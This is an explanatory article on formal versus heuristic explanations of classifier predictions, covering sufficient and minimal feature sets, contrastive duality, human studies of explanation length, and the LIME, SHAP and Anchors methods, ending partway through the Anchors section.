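# Short explanations of model predictions: heuristic methods and methods with guarantees

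## What makes an explanation of a prediction sufficient, and what makes it minimal?

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A bank's classifier might sort loan applications into "accept" and "reject". Many classifiers, including neural networks, output only the class, without a reason. A common kind of explanation names a few components of the input that account for the result. For example, an application was rejected because the applicant has no stable job and has a criminal record. Such an explanation has the form of a rule, so we can ask whether the rule holds for the model in every case and whether a shorter rule would be enough. Both questions have exact answers, though finding them can take a lot of computation.

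*Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, 2021) describes a bank whose model takes in seven yes/no facts about an applicant: stable job, over 40, previous loan, owns a house, has children, married, criminal record. Each fact is a feature. One applicant's seven values make up an instance, the input whose prediction somebody wants to explain. The input space contains every combination of values that the model accepts, here 2⁷ = 128 possible applicants. Features can also be numbers, such as an income or the brightness of a pixel, which makes the input space much larger or infinite but doesn't change the definitions.

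Suppose the model rejects an applicant who has no stable job and has a criminal record. Holding those two features at their values leaves five free, and so 32 possible applicants. If the model rejects all 32, the two features form a sufficient set: they force the prediction whatever the other features are. In symbols, write f for the classifier, x for the instance and F for the input space. A set S of features is sufficient when

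for every input z in F: if zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, then f(z) = f(x).

One exception among the 32 makes the claim false. Sampling can therefore refute sufficiency, but it can prove it only if the sample covers every matching input. Proving sufficiency requires showing that no input agrees with the instance on S but gets a different prediction. Researchers use the term oracle for a solver that decides whether such an input exists for a given model.

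The full set of features is always sufficient, since fixing all seven leaves only one applicant. For that reason, the definition in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) also requires that no smaller part of an explanation be sufficient by itself. An explanation can thus come with two guarantees, that the named features suffice and that none of them is superfluous, and a method can violate either one.

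### Three features, worked in full

A model with three binary features, x1, x2 and x3, is small enough to check by hand. It outputs 1 when x3 OR (x1 AND x2) holds, and 0 otherwise. Of the eight possible inputs, only (0,0,0), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) get the output 0. The instance to explain is (1,1,1), which gets 1. A set of features is sufficient here if none of the three inputs with output 0 has the same values as the instance on all the features in the set.

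| Features held at 1 | Matching input with output 0 | Sufficient? | Which feature could go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0,0) | no | |
| x1 | (1,0,0) | no | |
| x2 | (0,1,0) | no | |
| x3 | none | yes | none |
| x1, x2 | none | yes | none |
| x1, x3 | none | yes | x1 |
| x2, x3 | none | yes | x2 |
| x1, x2, x3 | none | yes | any one of them |

The explanation {x1} is not sufficient, because one of the four inputs with x1 = 1 does not get the output 1. A method that relies on sampling can easily miss this, since the other three inputs do. The share that do is the explanation's precision, which is 75% if all inputs are equally likely. The explanation {x1,x3} is sufficient but not minimal, because x3 alone forces the result.

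Two rows pass both tests, {x3} and {x1,x2}. Each is a subset-minimal explanation, a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. Only {x3} is a smallest explanation, a sufficient set with the fewest features. *Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) obtains the same two explanations from a small neural network at the same input. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) notes that every smallest explanation is subset-minimal, but not every subset-minimal explanation is smallest.

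To test whether a sufficient set is subset-minimal, it is enough to try removing each feature once, because adding a feature to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. Finding the smallest explanation may require searching beyond the subsets of the current one. For example, {x1,x2} and {x3} have no feature in common, so removing features from the first can't produce the second. Dropping features one at a time from the full set of three ends at {x3} if x1 or x2 goes first, and at {x1,x2} if x3 goes first.

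The difference can grow without limit as the number of features increases. *ExplAIner* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) uses a family of models that output 1 when the first n features are all 1 or the last p features are all 1. The all-ones instance then has exactly two subset-minimal explanations, one of n features and one of p. The three-feature model is the case n = 2, p = 1. With n = 100 and p = 1, a user could receive an explanation of 100 features, none of them removable, when a single feature would have been sufficient. The same family appears in a proof that an earlier logical query language for explanations can express "subset-minimal" but not "smallest", even for decision trees. The language can express that one set contains another, but it cannot compare sets by size.

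### Every input, or every possible input?

The word "every" in the definition of sufficiency covers all possible combinations of feature values, including those that never occur in practice. Suppose x1 = 1 means that an applicant has repaid an earlier loan, and x2 = 1 means that the applicant has had an earlier loan. No applicant can then have x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. Over all eight inputs, {x1} is not sufficient because of (1,0,0). If we exclude the impossible inputs, {x1} is sufficient and x2 is superfluous in {x1,x2}.

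Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, proved that accounting for such constraints never makes reasons longer and sometimes makes them shorter. Some later work includes the constraints in the definition itself. In *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (2026), for example, "every input" means every input that satisfies the constraints. A guarantee therefore applies only to a stated set of inputs, and two correct tools can return different explanations of the same prediction because they use different sets.

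If the number of features is fixed, a sufficient set always exists, because the whole instance is one. For inputs that vary in size, such as graphs, a sufficient set may not exist. According to *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026), whether one exists depends on the classifier and on which parts of an input the explainer may select.

### What would have to change

An applicant who has just lost a loan may care less about what forced the refusal than about what would reverse it. A contrastive set answers that: it is a set of features whose values can be changed, with the rest held fixed, so that the prediction changes. Formally, C is contrastive when

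for some input z in F: zᵢ = xᵢ for all i outside C, and f(z) ≠ f(x).

For the earlier input (1,1,1), changing any single feature leaves the output at 1, and so does changing x1 and x2 together, because x3 is still 1. Changing x1 and x3 gives (0,1,0), and changing x2 and x3 gives (1,0,0). Both have output 0, so the minimal contrastive sets are {x1,x3} and {x2,x3}.

Each of the two explanations shares a feature with each contrastive set. {x3} shares x3 with both, and {x1,x2} shares x1 with one and x2 with the other. Every sufficient set must share a feature with every contrastive set. If a sufficient set and a contrastive set had no feature in common, changing only the contrastive features could change the prediction while every feature of the sufficient set stayed fixed, which contradicts sufficiency. Conversely, any set S that shares a feature with every contrastive set is sufficient. If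 S were not sufficient, some input would agree with the instance on S but get a different prediction, and the features on which the two inputs differ would form a contrastive set that has no feature in common with S.

A set of features is sufficient exactly when it shares a feature with every contrastive set, which makes it a hitting set of the contrastive sets. The subset-minimal explanations are the minimal hitting sets, and the smallest explanation is the hitting set with the fewest features. Conversely, the minimal contrastive sets are the minimal hitting sets of the explanations.

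Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved this duality for classifiers in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. They derived it from a result in Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987), which examines which components of a system, if assumed faulty, would explain the difference between its observed and expected behaviour. For a classifier, the feature values of the instance contradict the false statement that the model does not give its actual prediction. A minimal set of feature values that is enough to produce this contradiction is an explanation, and a minimal set whose removal resolves it is a contrastive set.

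A feature that can flip the prediction on its own belongs to every explanation, a special case of the duality that Bassan and Katz state as a lemma. The three-feature model shows this at the instance (1,0,0), which *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) works through. The output there is 0, and setting either x2 or x3 to 1 flips it, so both features belong to every explanation and {x2,x3} is the only subset-minimal one. x1 appears in no subset-minimal explanation and in no minimal contrastive set. By a result in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a feature absent from all sets of one kind is always absent from all sets of the other. The earlier instance had two subset-minimal explanations, so the number can vary between predictions of the same model.

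### From circuit design to classifiers

The idea of a subset-minimal explanation is older than machine learning. In *The Problem of Simplifying Truth Functions*, Quine (1952) sought a practical procedure for finding the simplest equivalent of a logical formula. He defined a prime implicant of a formula as a conjunction of conditions that implies the formula and contains no shorter conjunction that also implies it. If the formula represents "the model outputs 1" and the conditions are feature values, a prime implicant that matches the instance is a subset-minimal explanation. Quine also showed that a whole formula can have no superfluous parts and still not be the simplest. His example has four clauses, none of which can be removed or shortened while preserving equivalence, but it has two equivalents with only three clauses.

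Researchers later used prime implicants to define diagnoses of faulty systems, as the survey *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) describes. Two groups first applied them to classifiers in 2018, having reached the idea in different ways.

*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) translated probabilistic classifiers into decision diagrams with identical outputs and computed prime implicants from the diagrams. One example is a university admissions model with four features: whether the applicant has work experience, is applying for the first time, passed the entrance exam and has good grades. An applicant with all four is admitted, and that decision has three explanations, each sufficient on its own: work experience and good grades; work experience, first-time status and the exam; or first-time status, the exam and good grades. On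 real data, a single prediction by a model that infers a US congressman's party from 16 votes had 30 explanations, and the two shortest contained nine votes each.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, based their explanations on abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to assumptions that would entail it. The observation is the prediction, the candidate assumptions are the instance's feature values, and the background theory is the model, written as a set of constraints. The method is not specific to one type of model, and they tried it on neural networks.

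The two starting points led to overlapping terminology. "Abductive explanation", "prime implicant explanation" and "minimal sufficient reason" all usually mean a subset-minimal explanation. "Sufficient reason" is more ambiguous, because some authors use it for any sufficient set and others only for a subset-minimal one. Shih and colleagues informally introduce their explanations as the "smallest subset" that makes the other features irrelevant, but their formal definition only rules out redundant features, and two of their three admissions explanations are longer than the third.

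Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva brought in logic because most explainers at the time, including LIME, SHAP and Anchors, were heuristic. Such methods select or score features without proving that the features suffice or that none is redundant. The 2018 paper objected that they gave no indication of how close their output came to a subset-minimal or a smallest explanation, so a user who received five features could not tell whether two would have been enough. It also noted that the heuristics could be kept, with an exact method used to check their explanations against the model and remove anything superfluous.

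## Do shorter explanations help people?

People can usually work through a short explanation faster than a long one, and they often prefer it. Experiments have found much less evidence that brevity leads to better decisions. This matters because removing every superfluous feature from an explanation takes computation, and finding the smallest explanation usually takes more. Researchers who develop such methods tend to justify the effort by appealing to psychology. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) calls concision important because people can process only a limited amount of information, and *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) compares kinds of explanation partly by their length and number. Both papers cite earlier cognitive research in support.

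### Memory, simplicity and the law

The argument from memory goes back to George Miller, who proposed in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory, which keeps information available while they use it. An item can combine several smaller ones, so the nine letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember one by one but easy to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) draw on Miller to suggest that explanations should respect some such limit, and they call the combined items cognitive chunks.

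The memory limit of about seven chunks is a weak guide to how long an explanation should be. It is a reason to prefer five features to fifty, but not to prefer two to three. Readers can also look back at an explanation on a screen, so they don't have to hold all of it in memory. The number of chunks may also depend on the reader: a missed payment, a default and a debt in collection may be one chunk to a loan officer and three to an applicant.

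In psychology, Lombrozo (2007) found that people prefer explanations that are both simple and highly probable, according to Lage and colleagues' summary. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence—Driven Symptom Checker* (Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Read and Marcus-Newhall about a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea. Participants preferred to explain all three symptoms by pregnancy rather than by a combination of three separate causes (she had stopped exercising, had mononucleosis and had a stomach virus).

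The pregnancy explanation lists fewer causes, and each one explains more. Sufficient sets are similar in that the fewer features an explanation fixes, the more inputs it covers. In the bank example, a sufficient set of two features settles the decision for 32 of the 128 possible applicants, while one of five features settles it for only four. With yes/no features, removing one doubles the number of inputs covered. Someone predicting how the model will treat the next applicant can therefore use a short explanation more often, regardless of memory limits.

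The law also provides some support for short explanations. In the United States, Regulation B entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific reasons. The official commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted that right in February 2025 in case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must cover the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result from the person's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough.

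Neither rule requires a sufficient set, so a lender can list four accurate reasons that would not force a refusal by themselves because a fifth fact also mattered. A guaranteed explanation can also be too long for the American guideline. For their prediction of a congressman's party, the shortest ones Shih and colleagues found contained nine votes each. The figure of four is a regulator's judgment about what applicants can use, and experiments may or may not support it.

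### What a longer rule list costs

Lage and colleagues measured the effect of length directly. They wrote lists of rules by hand, in the style of those that machine learning systems produce, and told participants that a system had learned the rules by studying aliens. They used aliens so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew, and each question was about a new alien. In one version, the rules recommended food to suit an alien's situation. A rule might recommend dairy or vegetables when it is rainy and the alien is grumpy or calm. In the other version, the rules recommended medicine to suit the alien's symptoms.

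Participants did three tasks. In simulation, they used the rules to work out a recommendation. In verification, they checked whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules. In the counterfactual task, they decided whether changing one observation would change whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules.

The researchers ran six experiments, three in each domain, and recruited 150 people for each. They excluded everyone who failed the practice questions and six people who took more than five minutes on a single question, which left 367 of the 900. In the experiments on length, 59 people remained for the food version and 69 for the medical one. Each answered 18 questions about lists of 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each recommendation. The other experiments varied how many new concepts a list defined, whether it named them, and how often it repeated the same conditions.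 The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly; "n.s." marks effects that were not statistically significant.

| Change to the rule list | Medical version | Food version |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 (n.s.) |
| One more term in each recommendation | +2.4 | +1.6 (n.s.) |
| One more new concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Concepts left unnamed inside the lines | −13.0 | −7.9 |
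| One more repetition of conditions | +1.9 (n.s.) | +0.9 (n.s.) |

Each extra line added about one second to readers' response time, so going from two lines to ten added eight or nine. With 66 significance tests across the six experiments, the corrected threshold is a p-value of about 0.0008 instead of the usual 0.05. The effect of extra lines is significant at that threshold in the medical version (p = 0.00001) but not in the food version (p = 0.003). Lage and colleagues write the reverse in their text, and they swap the two domains in another passage as well, but the p-values make clear which effect is significant. The estimated effects are close, so length probably affected readers similarly in both versions.

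No change to the explanations had a significant effect on accuracy. This may be partly because the instructions told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people who found a list difficult could take longer and still get the answer right. In pilot studies, where the researchers set time limits or asked for quick responses, accuracy was much lower. A clerk with a queue of customers might therefore make more mistakes with a longer list, but the main experiments did not test that.

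Participants also rated how hard each explanation was to use, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each extra line raised the rating by about 0.05 points in both domains. This effect was significant and adds up to 0.4 points between two lines and ten. Lage and colleagues caution that online workers earn more per hour when they finish sooner, so the ratings may partly reflect pay.

In the length experiments, the kind of question mattered more than the length of the list. Counterfactual questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and people got more of them wrong. An applicant who wants to know what would reverse a refusal is asking a counterfactual question, and might gain more from a contrastive set than from a slightly shorter rule list.

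The results on new concepts also make it harder to say what counts as a short explanation. The researchers expected that naming a recurring combination of conditions, and then using the name, would save time, but it slowed participants down. They were faster with fewer, denser lines than with a larger number of simple ones. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reported the same pattern in an earlier version of the study, which used only the verification task and lists of 2, 6 and 10 lines.

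### Fewer features, similar decisions

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used a task closer to making a decision with a model's help than checking a recommendation for an alien is. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its weights (a "clear" model) or only its predictions (a "black box").

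Everyone saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each, and the same rounded predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those with the clear two-feature model were best at guessing what the model would predict. They only had to remember that it added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. But they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did. Following it more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same outcome. In the third, 1,000 people gave estimates before and after seeing the model. The clear two-feature model did not move their estimates significantly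 further towards its predictions than the eight-feature black box did.

The researchers also included apartments that the model badly overpriced, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. This difference did not appear in the third experiment. It reappeared in the fourth, which had 800 people, but not when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment itself. The number of features had no strong effect on whether people caught the mistakes, so the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model.

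One result in these experiments does favour brevity for decisions. In the first two experiments, the people who saw all eight weights made the largest errors in their own price estimates and were also the worst at predicting the model's output. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and their initial analysis of the first experiment found no meaningful difference in price errors between the four groups. The result is some evidence that eight visible weights are too many for a layperson. It does not show that a short explanation is better than none, since people who saw the clear two-feature model did no better than those who saw a black box.

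### When people prefer the longer explanation

Preferences are easier to measure than decisions, and a recent experiment found that people clearly preferred shorter explanations. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) studied software that schedules meetings by adding up penalties for people's conflicting preferences. A user can ask why a meeting is at one time and not another. Suppose the chosen time has a penalty of 2, and the alternative has a penalty of 5, with 2 from one constraint and 3 from another. The explanation can leave out the constraint with the smaller penalty, because 3 is already more than 2. This resembles dropping an unnecessary feature from a sufficient set.

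The researchers recruited 130 people, kept 127 after attention checks, and showed them a schedule for two meetings. In one group, 64 people compared an explanation that cited two participants' preferences with one that cited three. 64% found the shorter explanation easier to understand, and 64% would have given it to somebody else. In the other group, 63 people compared an explanation that cited two preferences with one that cited four. 81% found the shorter one easier to understand, and 78% would have given it to somebody else. The study used a single invented schedule. It also asked only for people's opinions, so it did not test whether they understood the shorter explanation better.

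In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) studied a similar question for machine-learned rules and found no evidence that people prefer shorter ones. They generated pairs of rules about traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. Each pair had a shorter and a longer rule that covered a similar number of examples. People knew enough about these topics to understand the rules but not to check them. In nearly 3,000 judgments of which rule in a pair was more plausible, 390 people preferred the longer rule on two of the topics and showed no clear preference on the other two.

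Rachmut and colleagues asked which explanation was easier to understand, while Fürnkranz and colleagues asked which was more believable. Fürnkranz and colleagues themselves distinguish a model's comprehensibility (how few mistakes people make when they apply it) from its plausibility (how likely people are to accept it). By these definitions, a longer rule can be harder to use and still more convincing.

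That is a problem for anyone who judges explanations by asking people which they prefer. In the earlier three-feature model, {x1,x3} includes a superfluous feature, yet a reader could find it more convincing than {x3} because it seems to give more reasons. Fürnkranz and colleagues link their results to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a combination of conditions more probable than one of those conditions alone.

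Which features an explanation names can matter as much as how many it names. Fürnkranz and colleagues give examples from an earlier study, in which people rated rules about quality of life in cities. People gave high ratings to a rule based on a city having hosted the summer Olympics and low ratings to a rule based on the numbers of music records and companies associated with a city, although both rules were good predictors. An algorithm that minimises the number of features compares such rules only by their number of conditions, which is one for the Olympics rule and two for the other.

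A longer explanation is also sometimes better because it contains more of what the listener wants to know. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) describes Bob, who finds some of his milk gone and knows that one or both of his roommates, Charlie and Dana, drank it. If both did, naming Charlie is enough to account for the missing milk, but naming both tells Bob more. The paper cites psychological studies in which people often preferred explanations with more causal mechanisms, although it acknowledges that shorter explanations often seem better.

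The same thing can happen with a classifier. At the all-ones input of the three-feature model, {x3} is the smallest explanation, but {x1,x2} is also sufficient. Someone who sees only {x3} might wrongly conclude that changing x3 would change the output, even though the explanation is correct and contains nothing superfluous. The output would stay the same because x1 and x2 would still force it.

Studies of working systems point to a similar trade-off. Lage and colleagues cite a qualitative study by Kulesza and colleagues (2013), who separately varied how much of a recommendation system's reasoning its explanations covered and how accurate they were. Coverage was important for helping participants form a correct picture of how the system worked. Lage and colleagues also cite Bussone and colleagues (2015), who studied software that helps clinicians make diagnoses and treatment decisions. Overly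 detailed explanations increased clinicians' trust but led them to over-rely on the software. Short explanations, or none, prevented that over-reliance but reduced trust. On that evidence, whether a hospital has reason to keep explanations short depends on whether it is more concerned with getting staff to question the software or to adopt it.

The setting may explain some of the disagreement. Woodcock and colleagues report that people in laboratory studies tend to prefer simple explanations, whereas experiments in natural settings have found that complexity can increase satisfaction and that people want more complex explanations for more complex events. They add that many laboratory studies used psychology students or people screened for literacy, and that one in seven people in the UK would struggle to read a medicine label. People who struggle to read could need shorter explanations than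 the experiments suggest.

### Do rules help more than feature scores?

Explanations with guarantees are sufficient as well as short, and there is separate evidence on whether sufficiency helps people. Among heuristic explainers, a natural comparison is between LIME and SHAP, which score each feature's influence on the prediction, and Anchors, which gives a rule meant to hold for nearly all similar inputs. An Anchors rule is therefore similar in form to a sufficient set, but it comes without a proof of sufficiency.

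Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who created LIME and Anchors, compared them in a 2018 study of 26 students who had some training in machine learning. The students saw explanations of some of a model's predictions and then predicted what it would do with new inputs. Their predictions were more precise and took less effort with Anchors rules than with LIME's scores or no explanation.

Hase and Bansal (2020) got a less favourable result for rules. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) reports Hase and Bansal's figures along with two new experiments on other tasks. Each new experiment had 80 online participants, 20 for each kind of explanation. Participants answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions without it. In one experiment, they decided whether the model's output would rise if a given feature rose. In the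 other, they looked for signs that the model's training data was faulty, with missing ages replaced by an average. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Task | No explanation | LIME | SHAP | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output (Hase and Bansal) | 70.7% | 81.9% | not tested | 75.8% |
| Predict the effect of raising a feature | 48.6% | 69.4% | 41.4% | not tested |
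| Detect faulty training data | 40.7% | 48.0% | 67.4% | not tested |

In the first row, the scores from LIME helped more than the rules from Anchors, but each figure has a margin of seven to nine points and the ranges overlap. The other two rows contain no rules, but they show how much the ranking of methods depends on the task. LIME was significantly better than SHAP at helping people predict the effect of a change, but significantly worse at helping them find the faulty data. A result in favour of rules on one task would therefore be weak evidence that they help on another.

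Chen and colleagues also trained machine learning models to do the same tasks from the same information. Given LIME's scores, a model was right about the effect of raising a feature 93% of the time after four examples, and almost always after 1,000. People averaged 69% after 15 examples. The scores contained nearly all the information the task required, but many participants didn't manage to use it, a problem that proving an explanation correct does not solve.

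A newer experiment, which followed the design of the 2018 study by Ribeiro and colleagues, found a small advantage for rules. In *Beyond Attribution*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested 18 graduate students who knew machine learning but had no expertise in explanation methods. The students saw an image, a model's classification of it, and either scores for the objects in the image or an Anchors-style rule about which objects were enough for the classification. They then said whether the model would give the same label to each of five altered versions of the image. They said yes about equally often with scores (57%) and with rules (60%), but their yes answers were right 64% of the time with scores and 72% with rules. The sample was small, and the paper reports no significance test for this difference in accuracy.

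The rules were much more reliable than the people who used them. In automated tests on image models, rules of this kind applied to between 22% and 32% of altered images and were right about 97% of the time when they did. The students said yes to 60% of the images. The automated tests altered the images in a different way, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that students often said yes when the rule did not apply. If so, a proof that raised the rule's precision from 97% to 100% would remove only a small part of their errors, and making it obvious when a rule applies might remove more.

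People also bring their own beliefs to an explanation. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) compared LIME with SHAP among 46 people with technical training, using a model of Boston house prices. In a trial run, participants relied on their own beliefs about crime rates and schools instead of the explanation, so the researchers replaced the feature names with F1 to F5. Participants then predicted the model's decisions about equally well with either method, and did better when they also saw explanations of misclassified examples and of examples close to a different outcome. A bank could not hide the feature names from its customers, so in practice their existing beliefs would also affect how they use an explanation.

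### From these experiments to minimal explanations

None of these experiments gave people an explanation proved sufficient and minimal for a trained classifier. The case for computing such explanations for human readers therefore depends on an inference from other kinds of explanation, and that inference has several weak points.

First, the unit of length differs. Lage and colleagues varied the number of lines in a list of rules, where each line covers a different case and the reader has to find the one that applies. A sufficient set is a single rule, so a set of nine features is one line with nine conditions. The reader has to check all of them but doesn't have to search for the right line. The closest thing Lage and colleagues measured was the number of terms in a recommendation, which readers also had to process in full. Each term added about two seconds. If conditions in a sufficient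 set take about as long, cutting an explanation from nine features to six would save roughly six seconds. That could be worthwhile for a clerk who reads hundreds of explanations a day, but it hardly matters to an applicant who reads one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured length by the number of features, but they showed participants the formula for a whole model. A sufficient set explains only one prediction and has no weights to multiply, so eight conditions might not overload people the way eight weights seemed to.

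Most of the experiments also compared explanations that differed a lot in length, such as two features and eight, or two lines and ten. Making a sufficient set subset-minimal can remove much less, perhaps one feature out of nine. In the scheduling study, Rachmut and colleagues did test a difference of one item, between two items and three, and the preference there was the weakest they found. Their results don't show that people would notice a difference between eight items and nine.

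A superfluous feature in an explanation may mislead people. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused them because they have no stable job, a criminal record and no house, when the first two reasons were sufficient. The applicant may conclude that buying a house would help. Removing the third reason removes this misleading suggestion, which is a better argument for minimality than saving a second or two of reading time. Experiments that record speed or preference cannot settle this argument, because it concerns what people believe after reading an explanation.

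Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They would show different groups a subset-minimal explanation of the same classifier's prediction, that explanation with a superfluous feature added, or that explanation with a necessary feature missing. Each group would then predict the classifier's output for new inputs, only some of which match the explanation. Errors on matching inputs would show how much a sufficient explanation helps people, and errors on the others would show whether they mistake a sufficient condition for a necessary one. Researchers could also ask participants which features could change without affecting the prediction, to find out whether the superfluous feature had misled anyone.

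## How do LIME, SHAP and Anchors choose what to report, and what do they promise?

LIME, SHAP and Anchors all explain a prediction by running the model on many altered versions of the instance. LIME fits a simple formula to the outputs, SHAP uses them to give each feature a share of the prediction, and Anchors uses them to build a rule. None of the three guarantees that the reported features are enough to determine the prediction across the whole input space, or that every reported feature is needed.

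### LIME: a simple formula near the instance

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any type of model. It has four steps:

1. Divide the instance into components that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. Each component is either present (1) or absent (0).
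2. Remove random selections of components, for example by greying out patches, and record the model's output for each altered input.
3. Give each altered input z a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the instance x: π(z) = exp(−D(x,z)²/σ²), where σ controls how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear formula g, which multiplies each component by a number and adds up the results, using at most K components.

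The fit makes the following weighted error as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z′ lists which components are present in z, and f(z) is usually the probability the model assigns to the class. The user sets K. Comparing every choice of K components would take too long, so LIME selects them with Lasso, a regression technique that pushes small coefficients to zero.

Such a formula can misrepresent the three-feature model from earlier, which outputs 1 when x3 OR (x1 AND x2) holds. If we use all eight inputs and, for simplicity, weight them equally, the best linear fit is g = 0.25x1 + 0.25x2 + 0.75x3. It gives 1.25 at the instance (1,1,1) and 0.5 at (1,1,0), although the model outputs 1 for both. With K = 1, LIME would report x3, which happens to be the smallest explanation. With K = 2, it would add x1 or x2, which is unnecessary. If the model were x1 AND x2 AND x3, no two features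 would suffice, but LIME with K = 2 would still report only two.

LIME aims for local fidelity, meaning that the formula should behave like the model near the instance, but it may not achieve this. Ribeiro and colleagues note that there may be no faithful linear formula if the model is strongly non-linear near the instance, and they suggest telling the user how well the formula fits the samples. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also warns that the formula can differ greatly from the neural network it approximates.

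The choice of components also limits what LIME can express. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", a list of patches can't explain why. Random sampling is another source of error. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found that it makes the explanations statistically uncertain, although Ribeiro and colleagues had considered their method fairly robust to it.

### SHAP: shares of the difference from the average

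Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in 1953, in game theory, as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied them to models in a tool called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). SHAP treats the features as the players and divides among them the difference between the model's output for the instance and its average output.

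For any set S of features, let v(S) be the model's average output over the inputs that match the instance on S. The score of feature i is the amount that fixing i adds to this average, itself averaged over every order in which one could fix the n features:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S that do not contain i.

In the three-feature model, the average output is 5/8 if all inputs are equally likely. Fixing x3 = 1 before the other features raises the average to 1, a gain of 3/8. If only x1 or only x2 is already fixed, the average is 3/4 and x3 adds 1/4. If both are fixed, x3 adds nothing. Each of these cases accounts for two of the six possible orders, so the score of x3, its average gain, is 5/24, or about 0.21. The same calculation gives x1 and x2 a score of 1/12 each. The three scores add up to 3/8, the difference between the output of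 1 and the average of 5/8.

Lundberg and Lee list three properties that these scores have:

- Local accuracy: the scores and the average output add up to the model's output for the instance.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the instance gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score does not fall.

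Among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values have all three properties. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves this in full. The properties govern how scores add up and how they compare between models, not whether a group of features forces the prediction. In the example, the score of 5/24 does not show that fixing x3 is enough to force the prediction, whatever the values of x1 and x2.

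The guarantee applies to exact scores, which SHAP usually does not compute. The number of feature sets S doubles with each added feature, and 20 features have more than a million. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, therefore estimates the scores from a sample of sets. It uses a weighted regression like LIME's, but replaces LIME's closeness weights with weights that lead to Shapley values. With ten features, an altered input that keeps one or nine of them gets 70 times the weight of one that keeps five.

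Most models cannot run with features missing, so SHAP has to fill them in. A common shortcut treats the features as independent. This can produce impossible inputs, such as an applicant who has repaid a loan without having had one. The model's outputs for these inputs affect the scores.

### Anchors: a rule with few exceptions

An anchor is a rule such as "if the review contains 'not' and 'bad', the model predicts positive". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed the method (*Anchors*, 2018) partly because LIME users could not tell which other inputs an explanation covered. A rule makes this clear because it applies only to inputs that meet all its conditions.

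Anchors draws altered inputs from a distribution D and estimates the precision of a rule A:

prec(A) = the probability that f(z) = f(x), for z drawn from D among inputs that satisfy A.

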